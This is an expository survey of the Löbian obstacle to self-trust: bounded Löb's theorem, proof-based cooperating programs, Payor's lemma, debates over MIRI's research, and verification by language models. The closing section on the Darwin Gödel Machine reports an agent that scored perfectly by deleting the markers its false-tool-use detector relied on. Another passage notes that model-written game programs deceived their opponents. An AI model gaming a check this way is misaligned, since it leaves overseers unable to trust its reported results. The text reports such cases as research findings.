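Willard argues that practical problems such as global warming don't need short proofs that enormous numbers like 2^(2^100) exist, and that a reasoner's knowledge of its own consistency is worth losing those proofs. The first point is reasonable, but the second gives too much weight to an axiom that asserts its own theory's consistency. The reason to believe the axiom is Willard's separate proof that the theory is consistent, which uses stronger mathematics.

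The axiom also doesn't automatically let an agent trust a successor, even about a goal such as "never destroy the world". To infer from the successor's consistency that its safety claims are true, the agent must know that any calculation refuting such a claim can be written out as a proof. But the number that encodes this proof may be too large for Willard's theories to prove that it exists.

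## Agents that search for short proofs about each other

A proof budget guarantees that an agent's search for a proof will end. It also lets a parent trust its successor's proofs up to a fixed length, which Löb's theorem rules out for proofs of unlimited length. But a version of the theorem still applies to bounded proofs. Critch proved it in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), while studying programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate.

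### Löb's theorem with a budget

Write □ₙA for "A has a proof of at most n characters" in a proof system S, such as Peano arithmetic (PA). Let p(k) be a claim about a number k, and let f(k) be a computable limit on proof length. The bounded theorem is:

if S proves "for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)", then for some threshold S proves p(k) for every k above it.

S must be able to describe programs, use abbreviations, and write the number k in about log k characters. If a sentence has an n-character proof, E(n) characters must be enough to prove that it does, and S must be able to prove that E(n) is always enough. The limit f(k) must grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c, to leave room for these proofs about proofs. Critch expected E(n) to be proportional to n, in which case f(k) only has to grow faster than log k.

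The proof follows the unbounded one but also tracks proof length in characters. It uses a function g(k) that grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). If f(k) = k and the overhead E(n) is proportional to n, then g(k) = √k works.

1. The diagonal lemma supplies a claim L(k) that is equivalent to "□_g(k) L(k) → p(k)". One proof covers every k, so the proof for a particular k needs only about log k characters.
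2. Suppose L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. Then S can prove that it has one, using at most E(g(k)) characters. Putting these two proofs together with the equivalence gives a proof of p(k), which is shorter than f(k) if k is large.
3. By the theorem's premise, p(k) then holds. So for every large k, S proves "□_g(k) L(k) → p(k)", which is equivalent to L(k).
4. This proof also covers every large k at once, so each L(k) has a proof of about log k characters. That is shorter than g(k), so □_g(k) L(k) holds, and p(k) follows.

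A parent can still trust a successor's proofs of up to a trillion characters. The bounded theorem doesn't rule this out, because it requires one proof that covers every limit, whereas the parent's proof gets longer as the successor's limit rises. Roughly speaking, the parent's proof can't be too short. If PA can prove "if A has a k-character proof, then A" in far fewer than k characters, it can also prove A.

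In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked the theorem in Lean for a specific version of PA. They proved that the overhead is at most a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough when f(k) is k. This step took 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines, most of which AI agents wrote.

The threshold is still unknown, and *Math for AI safety* lists finding an explicit bound as an open problem. The existing proof doesn't cover practical budgets. Writing the budget k takes about log₂ k characters, so with an overhead of n¹⁶ the argument works only if k is larger than (log₂ k)¹⁶. Even if every other constant were 1, any useful budget would have to exceed about 3 × 10³² characters. The true threshold may be much lower.

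### A prisoner's dilemma between programs

In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get $2 each and two defectors get $1 each, but if only one player defects, the defector gets $3 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose each player submits a program that reads the other program's code before choosing. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz considered a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If one player submits this program, the other does best by submitting it too. But adding a comment to one copy makes both programs defect.

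FairBot bases its choice on what its opponent will do rather than on how the opponent's code is written. Given a budget k, it searches for a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate, so no opponent can exploit it if its proof system is sound. Against a program that always defects, it finds no such proof and defects, and both players get $1. If the opponent is certain to halt, consistency is enough, because PA can prove the correct result of any finite computation and a consistent system cannot also prove a wrong one. If the system were inconsistent and the budget large enough, FairBot would "prove" that the defector cooperates, so it would cooperate and get nothing.

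Against a copy of itself, FairBot seems to face an endless regress, with each program waiting for proof that the other will cooperate. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none of them got it right at first. The bounded theorem settles it:

1. Let p(k) be the claim that FairBot with budget k cooperates with its copy.
2. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot's search finds it and FairBot cooperates, so p(k) is true. S can prove this for every k by examining the code.
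3. By the bounded theorem, S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.
4. The proof for a particular k needs only about log k extra characters, so for large k it fits within the budget. Both programs find it, cooperate and get $2.

Neither player could do better by submitting a different program, because FairBot never lets a defector collect $3.

The two budgets don't have to match, but a large enough gap can prevent cooperation. Suppose one FairBot has a budget of 1,000 characters and the other has a budget that takes 2,000 digits to write. The first has too few characters to state the claim it needs to prove, so it defects, and then so does the second. Critch fixes this by letting the search limit grow with the length of the opponent's code. If the overhead is proportional to n, an extra 7n² characters for an opponent n characters long is enough. Any two agents that cooperate when they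 find a proof within such a limit will cooperate with each other if both budgets are above some threshold.

### Small changes that reverse the outcome

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied several variations on FairBot. The table shows outcomes for large, equal budgets.

| Program | Searches for a proof that | If it finds one | Otherwise | Against its copy | Against FairBot |
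|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | the opponent cooperates | cooperates | defects | both cooperate | both cooperate |
| CUPOD | the opponent defects | defects | cooperates | both defect | only CUPOD cooperates |
| CIMCIC | if it cooperates, so does the opponent | cooperates | defects | both cooperate | both cooperate |
| DIMCID | if it cooperates, the opponent defects | defects | cooperates | both defect | both defect |

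CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", cooperates unless it finds a proof within its length budget that its opponent defects. If there were a short enough proof that two copies defect against each other, they would find it and defect. This is the premise of the bounded theorem with "defect" in place of "cooperate", so both defect, even though each cooperates by default. The budget matters here too. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD cooperates if its budget is 10 characters, because no proof is that short, but defects if its budget is a billion.

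The theorem therefore makes bad predictions fulfil themselves as readily as good ones. Suppose each of two reactor controllers shuts down if it finds a proof that the other will. With large enough proof-search budgets, both shut down even if neither reactor has a fault. A commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb* calls the property □x → x "harmful fatalism" when x is bad. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions about to reveal their inner workings to each other should first adopt a policy more like FairBot's if they have been cooperating only because they lack evidence that the other side will defect.

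In 2022 the outcome of FairBot against CUPOD was only a conjecture. CUPOD is FairBot with the two actions swapped, which suggests that they should act in opposite ways, but proofs about cooperation and defection might differ in length. Duclaux and colleagues avoided this problem with a proof system that treats the actions symmetrically. It adds two names for the actions to PA, with an axiom that one is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Swapping the names throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length, so the two programs take opposite actions. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. In this system, the result holds for every budget the two share.

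DIMCID was meant to defect only against opponents that would exploit it, and the 2022 paper stated that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that this is wrong. With a large enough budget, DIMCID defects against everyone. If it had a short proof that it will defect, it could derive "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", because the "if" part would be false. It would then defect, so the bounded theorem applies whatever the opponent does. (This argument depends on how classical logic treats "if". In the relevant logic R, a false "if" part isn't enough to make a conditional true.)

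### True facts that don't fit the budget

Suppose a program searches for a proof, up to some length limit, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, the proof's conclusion would be false, so in a sound system the search fails and the program defects. No proof within the limit can show that it defects, but a longer proof can, by checking that no string up to the limit is such a proof.

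This causes trouble when an opponent cooperates only because its own search has failed. In an example from Duclaux and colleagues, a program cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. It searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, and cooperates if it finds none. It cooperates with FairBot, but FairBot can cooperate in return only if it proves, within k characters, that a search with budget k fails. Such a proof would lead to a proof of about k characters that PA has no contradiction of about that length. Nobody knows whether consistency proofs can be this short. If they can't, FairBot defects and takes $3 from an opponent that cooperated.

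The same question affects PrudentBot, which is designed to exploit opponents that cooperate with everyone. PrudentBot cooperates only if it proves that its opponent cooperates with it and would defect against a constant defector. The original version had no limit on proof length and made the second check in a stronger theory that includes the consistency of PA. Duclaux and colleagues showed that a bounded version exists, but whether it cooperates with its own copy, or with FairBot, depends on the open question. The outcomes of 9 of the 78 pairings among their twelve programs also depend on it.

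They also simulated populations of eight programs in which the more successful ones became more common. If the short consistency proofs don't exist, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. If the proofs do exist, about 96% of the populations did.

### Finding the proof in time

Even a modest budget allows far too many possible proofs to check. Critch and colleagues' sample code tries every string of Python's 100 printable characters in alphabetical order, and 10¹⁰⁰ of those strings are 50 characters long.

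The theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, so an agent can try likely proofs first. If two FairBots each start with the proof that they cooperate, they finish almost immediately. An opponent could even supply the proof, because the agent can check it quickly and reject it if it's invalid. Critch and colleagues conjectured that with a good search method, two such agents could run and cooperate on an ordinary home computer. Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcomes by proving theorems about the programs, because running the full searches would be impractical. Finding a proof is still hard when the opponent's code is complicated, and FairBot defects if it can't analyse that code, even if the opponent would cooperate.

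Simulation can take less computation than proof search. *Math for AI safety* describes programs that usually simulate the opponent and respond to the result, but sometimes act without simulating. Suppose a program cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise copies the simulated opponent's move. When two copies play each other, the nested simulations reach an average depth of about 100 and always end with a copy that cooperates outright, so both cooperate. But a program that always defects can exploit this one 1% of the time.

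### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a simpler route to cooperation. Let x be the claim that everyone in a group cooperates. FairBot's rule amounts to cooperating if x is provable. Payor's agents instead cooperate if they can prove □x → x, which means that the group cooperates if its cooperation is provable. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* calls this property trustworthiness. Payor's Lemma states that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x.

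| Line | PA proves | By |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | logic alone |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | necessitation and distribution, from 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | the supposition |
| 4 | □x → x | chaining 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | necessitation, from 4 |
| 6 | x | modus ponens, from 3 and 5 |

The proof doesn't need internal necessitation or an extra self-referential sentence, because x is already about agents that examine x. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* estimates that proving cooperation this way takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 through Löb's theorem. The proof also works when the agents use different proof systems, provided each extends PA. In that case, □x means that x is provable in every agent's system.

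However, these agents are easier to exploit than FairBot. Against a constant defector, x is false, so if PA is consistent, x has no proof and □x → x is true. An agent that uses PA can't prove □x → x, because that would prove PA consistent, so it correctly defects. But an agent that uses a stronger system that proves PA consistent would cooperate with a defector whose listed system is PA.

Limits on proof length cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent searches for a proof of at most m characters that "if x has a proof of at most k characters, then x". Against a defector, PA can prove this by showing that it has no contradiction of about k characters. That proof's length is at most polynomial in k, so an agent with a large enough m finds it and cooperates with the defector. The six-line argument requires m to be slightly larger than k, because line 2 adds a few characters to a proof of x.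 Whether the agent is safe with such an m depends on the same open question about short consistency proofs. Making k much larger than m would protect the agent, but line 2 would then fail and we would need the bounded Löb theorem.

### Payor's lemma with probabilities

According to the online reference entry *Payor's Lemma*, the lemma is interesting partly because it may extend to probabilities, unlike Löb's theorem. Suppose two agents share coherent probabilities that satisfy outer reflection, and each cooperates if the probability that both cooperate is above 90%. They could be certain that both will cooperate or certain that both will defect. Either belief would make itself true, so these assumptions don't guarantee cooperation.

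Payor's argument still works if □x means "Prob(x) is above 90%" and we replace "PA proves" with "the agent is certain of". Line 2 holds if the agent is certain that its probabilities are coherent, because x implies □x → x, so x can't be more probable than □x → x. Line 5 holds by outer reflection, since an agent that is certain of a sentence is also certain that the sentence's probability is above 90%. Agents that follow Payor's rule are therefore certain of x, so they cooperate. If their thresholds differ, we can use the highest one in □x.

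But this rule also makes them cooperate with defectors. Against a constant defector, an agent assigns x a probability of 0. By outer reflection, it is certain that Prob(x) is below 90%, which makes the "if" part of □x → x false. It is therefore certain of the whole implication, so it cooperates and gets nothing. An agent that uses PA avoids this mistake only because PA can't prove that a false sentence has no proof. Also, no program can compute the probabilistic agent's coherent probabilities.

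Critch and colleagues handle randomness more safely by having the agent search for proofs about probabilities. Their agent cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and otherwise defects. If q is 90%, a defecting opponent can exploit it at most 10% of the time. With a high enough limit on proof search, two copies both cooperate at least 80% of the time, or 81% if their random choices are independent.

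## What carries over to trained systems

The agents described so far follow rules that somebody wrote down. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights until it predicts text well or earns high rewards, and nobody gives it axioms. Whether such a system faces the Löbian obstacle depends on which premises of the argument it satisfies.

### Checking the premises

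The table compares a language model that answers questions freely with a system that uses the same model to search for proofs but acts only when a proof checker accepts one.

| Premise | Model answering freely | System acting only on checked proofs |
|---|---|---|
| A program can list what it accepts | Yes, if its weights are fixed | Yes |
| It accepts whatever follows from what it accepts | No | Yes, within its search limit |
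| What it accepts is consistent | Almost certainly not | Yes, if the proof system is |
| Arithmetic can describe how it works | Yes | Yes |
| It acts only on proof | No | Yes |

The first row can apply to a network even though a network has no axioms to list. A program could put the sentences of arithmetic to the network one by one and record those that get a "yes". If the network can give different answers to the same question, the program could record the sentences for which "yes" has a probability above one half. The recorded sentences then serve as the axioms. The list depends on how the program words its questions, since a network may answer "yes" to one wording of a sentence and "no" to another.

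The second premise fails because a network can accept A and "if A, then B" but reject B. The proof of Löb's theorem depends throughout on inferring B from the other two. But this failure protects the network less than it might seem to. Schwarz's version of the argument covers everything an agent could deduce from its beliefs, and a model that reasons for hours before acting relies on more and more of those consequences.

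If the network accepts contradictory sentences, we can deduce anything from them in classical logic, including that they are consistent. Löb's theorem then sets no useful limit, but the beliefs are also useless as a basis for proof. In practice, a network doesn't infer every sentence from one contradiction. It resembles a paraconsistent reasoner in this respect, but no rule of inference stops its contradictions from spreading.

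The last premise matters most. An agent that builds a successor because the successor will probably do well doesn't need to prove the soundness schema first.

Self-reference can cause problems even for a system that uses none of this logic. Suppose a network must answer yes or no to "Will you answer no to this question?" Either answer is wrong. Any program that must answer questions about programs that can run it has the same problem, however it computes its answers.

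### The case for studying logical agents

MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, calls it unlikely that real agents will act only on proofs, but describes proof as the best formal model then available. The argument starts from the Vingean principle, that an agent can judge a smarter successor only in general terms. Proofs allow this because we can prove that all of a program's actions have some property without knowing what the actions are.

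In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, asked four of its technical advisers and eight outside academics to assess MIRI's recent work. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that MIRI's theoretical research had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

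Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered. Its reasons for funding MIRI at all included MIRI's early work on giving AI systems the right values and doubts about its own assessment. A year later it recommended another $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, 2017).

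One of the reviewers expected advanced agents to reason by heuristics, using logic where it helps, and doubted that problems in the foundations of logic would affect them. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, agreed in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that practical systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. But he argued that a heuristic that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work well.

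The results on probabilistic truth predicates support both sides of this exchange. A coherent agent can know its own probabilities approximately, though not exactly, but such agents can still put off pressing a button forever, with each one leaving it to its successor.

Another reviewer suggested adding soundness axioms up to some large finite depth. Soares replied that this helps in a sense, but that MIRI was using the obstacle to find out what existing theories of reasoning lacked, and wasn't planning to run arithmetical agents or looking for a big enough number. He also agreed with another reviewer that principled probabilistic reasoning probably wouldn't face the same difficulty, noting that people trust themselves most of the time.

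By then the remaining disagreement had little to do with Löb's theorem. Soares thought advanced AI would be much harder to make safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and that basic research could more easily change which kind of AI came first. The most capable systems of 2026 did come from deep learning, so the advisers were right about the kind of system any theory would have to fit. That doesn't settle whether such systems are safe without the understanding Soares wanted.

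### Trust based on a track record

Paul Christiano had made the main argument against treating self-trust as a special problem. He was one of the four advisers and co-wrote the paper on the probabilistic truth predicate. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he considers an agent that shares our values and estimates quantities as well as we do. He argues that the good a successor would do is just another quantity to estimate. If the agent doesn't predictably overestimate or underestimate such quantities, it will give the successor the right weight in its decisions.

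On this view, an agent should treat its own judgments much like those of a wise colleague, as strong evidence that new information can override. Christiano gives the example of a sentence X, "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". An agent that learns it has given X a probability of 49% should then believe X. This works if X is about the probability the agent gave before it learned this. If X is about the agent's probability at every moment, believing X makes it false, and the agent faces the same problem again.

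One reason to want proof anyway is that small risks add up over a long series of self-modifications. To keep the total risk over a billion changes to about 1%, each change could carry a risk of only about one in 100 billion, which testing could hardly establish. Christiano replies that the number of important changes is more like ten, because ten improvements of 30% each make a system nearly 14 times as efficient, and by then it has moved beyond the original designers' work. With ten changes, a 1% risk each adds up to about 10%. That is still a lot if a failure would be permanent, but Christiano adds that earlier versions can monitor their successors, and that separate supervisory systems are unlikely to fail together.

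The argument is convincing about Löb's theorem, since an agent of this kind never needs the soundness schema. But it assumes that the agent's estimates of its successors are unbiased, a condition that trained systems don't automatically satisfy. The tiling proof of Demski and colleagues relies on a similar assumption.

One of the 2016 reviewers gave the example of Q-learning, a popular method of training by reward that tends to overestimate how good the agent's situation is. It estimates the value of each action and takes the highest estimate, which is often too high by chance. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to evaluate it.

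An agent that chooses among possible successors has the same problem. Suppose it considers ten worthless changes to itself, and its estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best-looking change will seem to be worth about 1.5 points. The agent could correct for this by evaluating that change again on fresh data. The reviewer thought this kind of research more promising than theorems about the long run. Soares agreed that it was worth doing but expected other researchers to do it.

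### Proofs from a prover that nobody has to trust

A language model can write a proof that we can rely on without trusting the model, because proof assistants have a small core program, the kernel, which checks that each step follows from the rules. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing formal proofs is therefore one of the best uses of language models. If the model writes an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it and the model has to try again.

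Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, working largely on its own. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. People can accept the result without reading all those lines, but someone has to confirm that the final statement and its definitions express Fermat's theorem.

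The same method works for software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs total 180 million lines.

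EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantee covers 239 entry points, places where a test program feeds data into a library. For any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing every input would be impossible, because the number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits.

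None of this requires self-trust, because each claim is about a software library and the checker examines the proof after Claude has written it. The Löbian obstacle arises only for proofs that nobody has seen yet. For claims that a program never crashes, as for goals such as "never destroy the world", we only need the proof system to be consistent.

The guarantee depends on an accurate description of the computer, here a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, so a faulty chip could still crash the program. The guarantee also requires an exact statement of what should be proved. There is one for "exits normally" but not for "gives good medical advice", so the success with software doesn't extend to the judgment of the model that wrote the proofs.

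### When the checker has to be checked

Kleppmann describes the proof checker as a small program that is itself verified. "Verified" could mean that the checker is proven to follow the rules of its logic, so that it accepts a proof of A only if A is a theorem. This is an ordinary fact about a program, and the same logic may be able to prove it. "Verified" could also mean that the theorems are proven to be true, but this is the soundness schema, and by Löb's theorem a consistent system cannot prove the whole schema for itself.

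In 2006, John Harrison used the proof assistant HOL Light to prove that a weaker version of its logic, without the axiom that an infinite set exists, is consistent. To prove the full logic consistent, he had to add a stronger axiom. In both cases, the logic he used was stronger than the one he proved consistent.

A system that replaces its own proof checker can avoid needing a stronger logic each time if its designer only requires it to prove that the new, faster checker accepts nothing except theorems of the original logic. If that logic is sound, every later checker will meet the same standard. The designer can draw this conclusion, but the system still can't prove that the theorems are true.

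In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes something similar for programs that rewrite themselves. Every modification must carry a proof, so one can prove properties of the system even though its code changes. Amin argues that progress in verification and language models is a reason to revisit such systems.

Suppose the property is that the system never deletes its activity log. Each proof has to show that the new code keeps the log until the next modification, which will need its own proof. The designer can then argue by induction that the log is safe forever. For the system to make the same argument, it would have to prove that whatever its checker accepts in the future will be true. If the checker uses the system's own logic, the Löbian obstacle returns.

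MIRI had tried to build tools for this kind of reasoning. In one of the papers reviewed in 2016, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a reflection principle in the logic HOL. Their outside reviewer was more impressed than the reviewers of the other papers were, but noted that they hadn't tried it on a self-updating program. Such a program would also seem to need a working proof checker inside HOL, the reviewer added, and they hadn't built one. Soares reported that the follow-on project was going slowly because HOL itself needed more development.

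### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Some recent theorems apply to any program that answers questions, including a trained network. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, consider a system A that can either answer a question or reply "don't know". They define three properties:

- A is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A is trusted by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate.
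- A reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three. The proof uses the task of deciding whether a program halts on every input.

Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that takes another program P and a trace T, a step-by-step record of a run. G first checks whether T is a genuine record of A examining P and concluding that P is well-behaved. If not, G halts. Otherwise, G runs P on the same pair (P, T) and returns a different output from P's.

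If A is accurate, G is well-behaved, because the only risky step is running P, and G takes it only after A has correctly certified that P halts. But an accurate A can't certify G as well-behaved. If it did, we could give G its own code and the record of that run. G would then run itself on the same input, which would make it run itself again, and so on forever, so the certificate would be wrong. Yet anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove in a few lines that G halts.

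Because the argument uses traces, it applies to systems whose answers vary randomly. If such a system had even a tiny chance of certifying G, there would be a possible record of a run in which it did so, and G could receive that record as input.

The proof doesn't depend on the second party being human, and Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim to prove that people can do something machines can't. A second AI system that assumes A is accurate can also solve the problem about G. But if A makes the same assumption about itself and acts on it, A will wrongly certify G. This is the same pattern as the ladder of theories, with "trusts" in place of "proves the soundness of". We could train a new system to recognise G, but there would then be a new G for that system.

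The human solution also depends on A being accurate. If A is inaccurate, G may run forever, and the short proof that it halts starts from a false assumption. Someone who is 99% sure that A is accurate can be only about 99% sure that G halts.

A version with a time limit is closer to practice. Suppose a program asks A whether the program itself will halt within T steps. The program halts at once if A answers no, and otherwise runs forever. If an accurate A answered no with enough time to spare, the program would halt within T steps and make the answer wrong. So the program doesn't halt within T steps, but A has to reply "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps. If T is a trillion, someone who trusts A can use this argument to skip almost a trillion steps of calculation.

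The same method applies to safety screening. Suppose a program runs A to check whether the program itself is harmless, and does something harmful only if A approves it. An accurate A can't approve the program, so the program never does any harm. People who trust A can know this, although A can't confirm it. The result holds only if A always finishes and never enters a harmful state itself.

Allowing some error doesn't remove the limit. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system whose chance of answering "halts" must be within 25 percentage points of the program's real chance of halting, with the same requirement for "does not halt". If the system always finishes, some program provably halts with at least 99% probability, but the system always abstains on it.

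Today's language models don't meet the definition of accuracy, since they make false claims even about ordinary subjects. The theorems limit what better training could achieve, but don't explain most of the errors that models make now. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also speculate that as AI systems become more general, it may become plausible for a program to call one and depend on its verdict about that same program.

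According to *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024), any AI that always answers, and treats equivalent questions alike as people do, will give plausible but wrong answers infinitely often on certain problems, some of them in basic arithmetic. Another AI can get the same set of problems right if it doesn't have to handle every equivalent wording. Here too, a system that can reply "I don't know" has an alternative to giving a wrong answer.

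A third result is about training. According to the University of Cambridge, Matthew Colbrook and others have shown that for some problems a good neural network exists, but an inherently trustworthy one can't be built. This has less to do with self-trust than the other two results, because the difficulty is in finding the right network rather than in what a network can conclude about itself.

### Betting against a language model

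Experiments on trained models can measure exploitability directly. In 2024 Daniel Paleka and colleagues asked language models for the probabilities of logically related events, then calculated the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against the answers. Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate.

Checking whether a trained model's probabilities are consistent tests the classical idea that incoherent probabilities cost money. It doesn't test the logical induction criterion, which allows incoherent prices on any particular day. Consistent probabilities can also be inaccurate. A model that gives every event and its negation a 50% chance passes the simplest check, that the two probabilities sum to 1, even though its probabilities carry no information about the world.

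### Small networks that check their own steps

Much smaller networks make it possible to measure how self-checking works. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained transformers (the type of network behind language models) with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. The networks learned to multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles one step at a time. After each step, the network labelled that step correct or incorrect. The program running the network discarded any step labelled incorrect and let the network try again. The networks learned this labelling from examples marked by a rule-based checker.

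Yu and colleagues first worked out when this should help in a simplified model. Let μ be the chance that a proposed step is correct, e₋ the chance of rejecting a correct step, and e₊ the chance of accepting a wrong one. With unlimited attempts, the chance that an accepted step is correct is

μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊].

This is higher than μ exactly when e₋ + e₊ is below 1, so the checker only has to be better than random guessing. Suppose 90% of proposed steps are correct, and the checker rejects 10% of the correct steps and accepts half of the wrong ones. About 94% of the accepted steps are then correct. For a problem with ten steps, the chance of a correct answer rises from 35% to 55%, and fewer than two extra steps have to be proposed on average.

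In the experiments, the networks trained on multiplication problems with up to eight digits and puzzles with up to 53 blank cells. Yu and colleagues also tested them on harder problems, with nine or ten digits or up to 62 blanks. Self-checking improved accuracy on the harder of the familiar problems for the 4- and 16-million-parameter networks, but not for the smallest ones. A high rate of rejecting correct steps did the most damage. The best 4-million-parameter Sudoku network matched OpenAI's o3-mini, and the best 16-million-parameter multiplication network beat DeepSeek-R1 on problems of the sizes it had trained on. (Both were well-known language models in early 2025.)

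Learning to check also made some networks better at solving problems without checking. The effect was clearest in multiplication, where simple correct-or-incorrect labels greatly reduced the advantage of the larger networks. Yu and colleagues suggest that learning the labels improves the network's internal representation of the problem.

Letting the network go back to earlier steps after several rejections helped with Sudoku but not with multiplication. A wrong Sudoku board often visibly breaks a rule, for example by having two 7s in the same row, whereas finding an error in a half-finished multiplication means recalculating everything so far.

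Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the networks for correct final answers, then raised accuracy on problems of familiar sizes but changed it little on larger ones. The networks rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones, so they didn't become better checkers overall. Rejections use up attempts, which were limited during training, so training favored accepting steps.

Suppose that in the example above, such training cut the share of correct steps rejected from 10% to 2% but raised the share of wrong steps accepted from 50% to 80%. The network would need fewer attempts, but with unlimited attempts its chance of solving the ten-step problem would fall from 55% to 42%. It would also approve its own work more often, so a designer who measured only that would think it had improved.

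The experiment supports Christiano's view that useful self-trust can rest on measured reliability, without a proof of soundness. It doesn't test the Löbian obstacle, because the networks judge steps in multiplication and Sudoku, not claims about their own judgments. Yu and colleagues could measure the error rates because they had a perfect checker to compare with, which an agent would lack when approving a successor smarter than any available checker.

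### Programs that read each other's code

Language models can also play the games that proof-based cooperation was designed for. In 2025 Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had models write programs to play against each other, with the source code visible to both sides. Some programs cooperated, some maximised their own payoff and some deceived their opponents.

This tests one of the theory's assumptions, that models can use visible code. It doesn't test the bounded version of Löb's theorem, because the programs didn't have to search for proofs about each other. Cooperation in such a game also doesn't show that the models reason as FairBot does, since a program can cooperate because it recognises a familiar strategy or copies its opponent's last move.

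### Self-modification by testing

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the proof with tests. It starts with a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives the model tools and instructions. The agent edits that code, leaving the model unchanged, to produce a new agent, which attempts a set of programming tasks. The system keeps working agents in an archive and picks the parents of later agents from it.

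Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The system avoided the Löbian obstacle because it never needed a proof that a new agent would do well. The experiment therefore doesn't test any of the logical ways around the obstacle, but it shows that self-modification can work without them when failures do little harm and the system can keep the old version.

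Later in 2025, a follow-up called the Huxley-Gödel Machine judged each agent by how well its descendants performed, because its designers had found that an agent's own score predicted this poorly. This is closer to the problem a parent faces in the theory, but the system builds the descendants and tests them, which works only if none of them can do lasting damage.

Tests can also reward the wrong thing. In one run, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detection program relied on. Requiring a proof wouldn't have prevented this if the property to prove had been "the detection program finds no false claims", because the change made that true.
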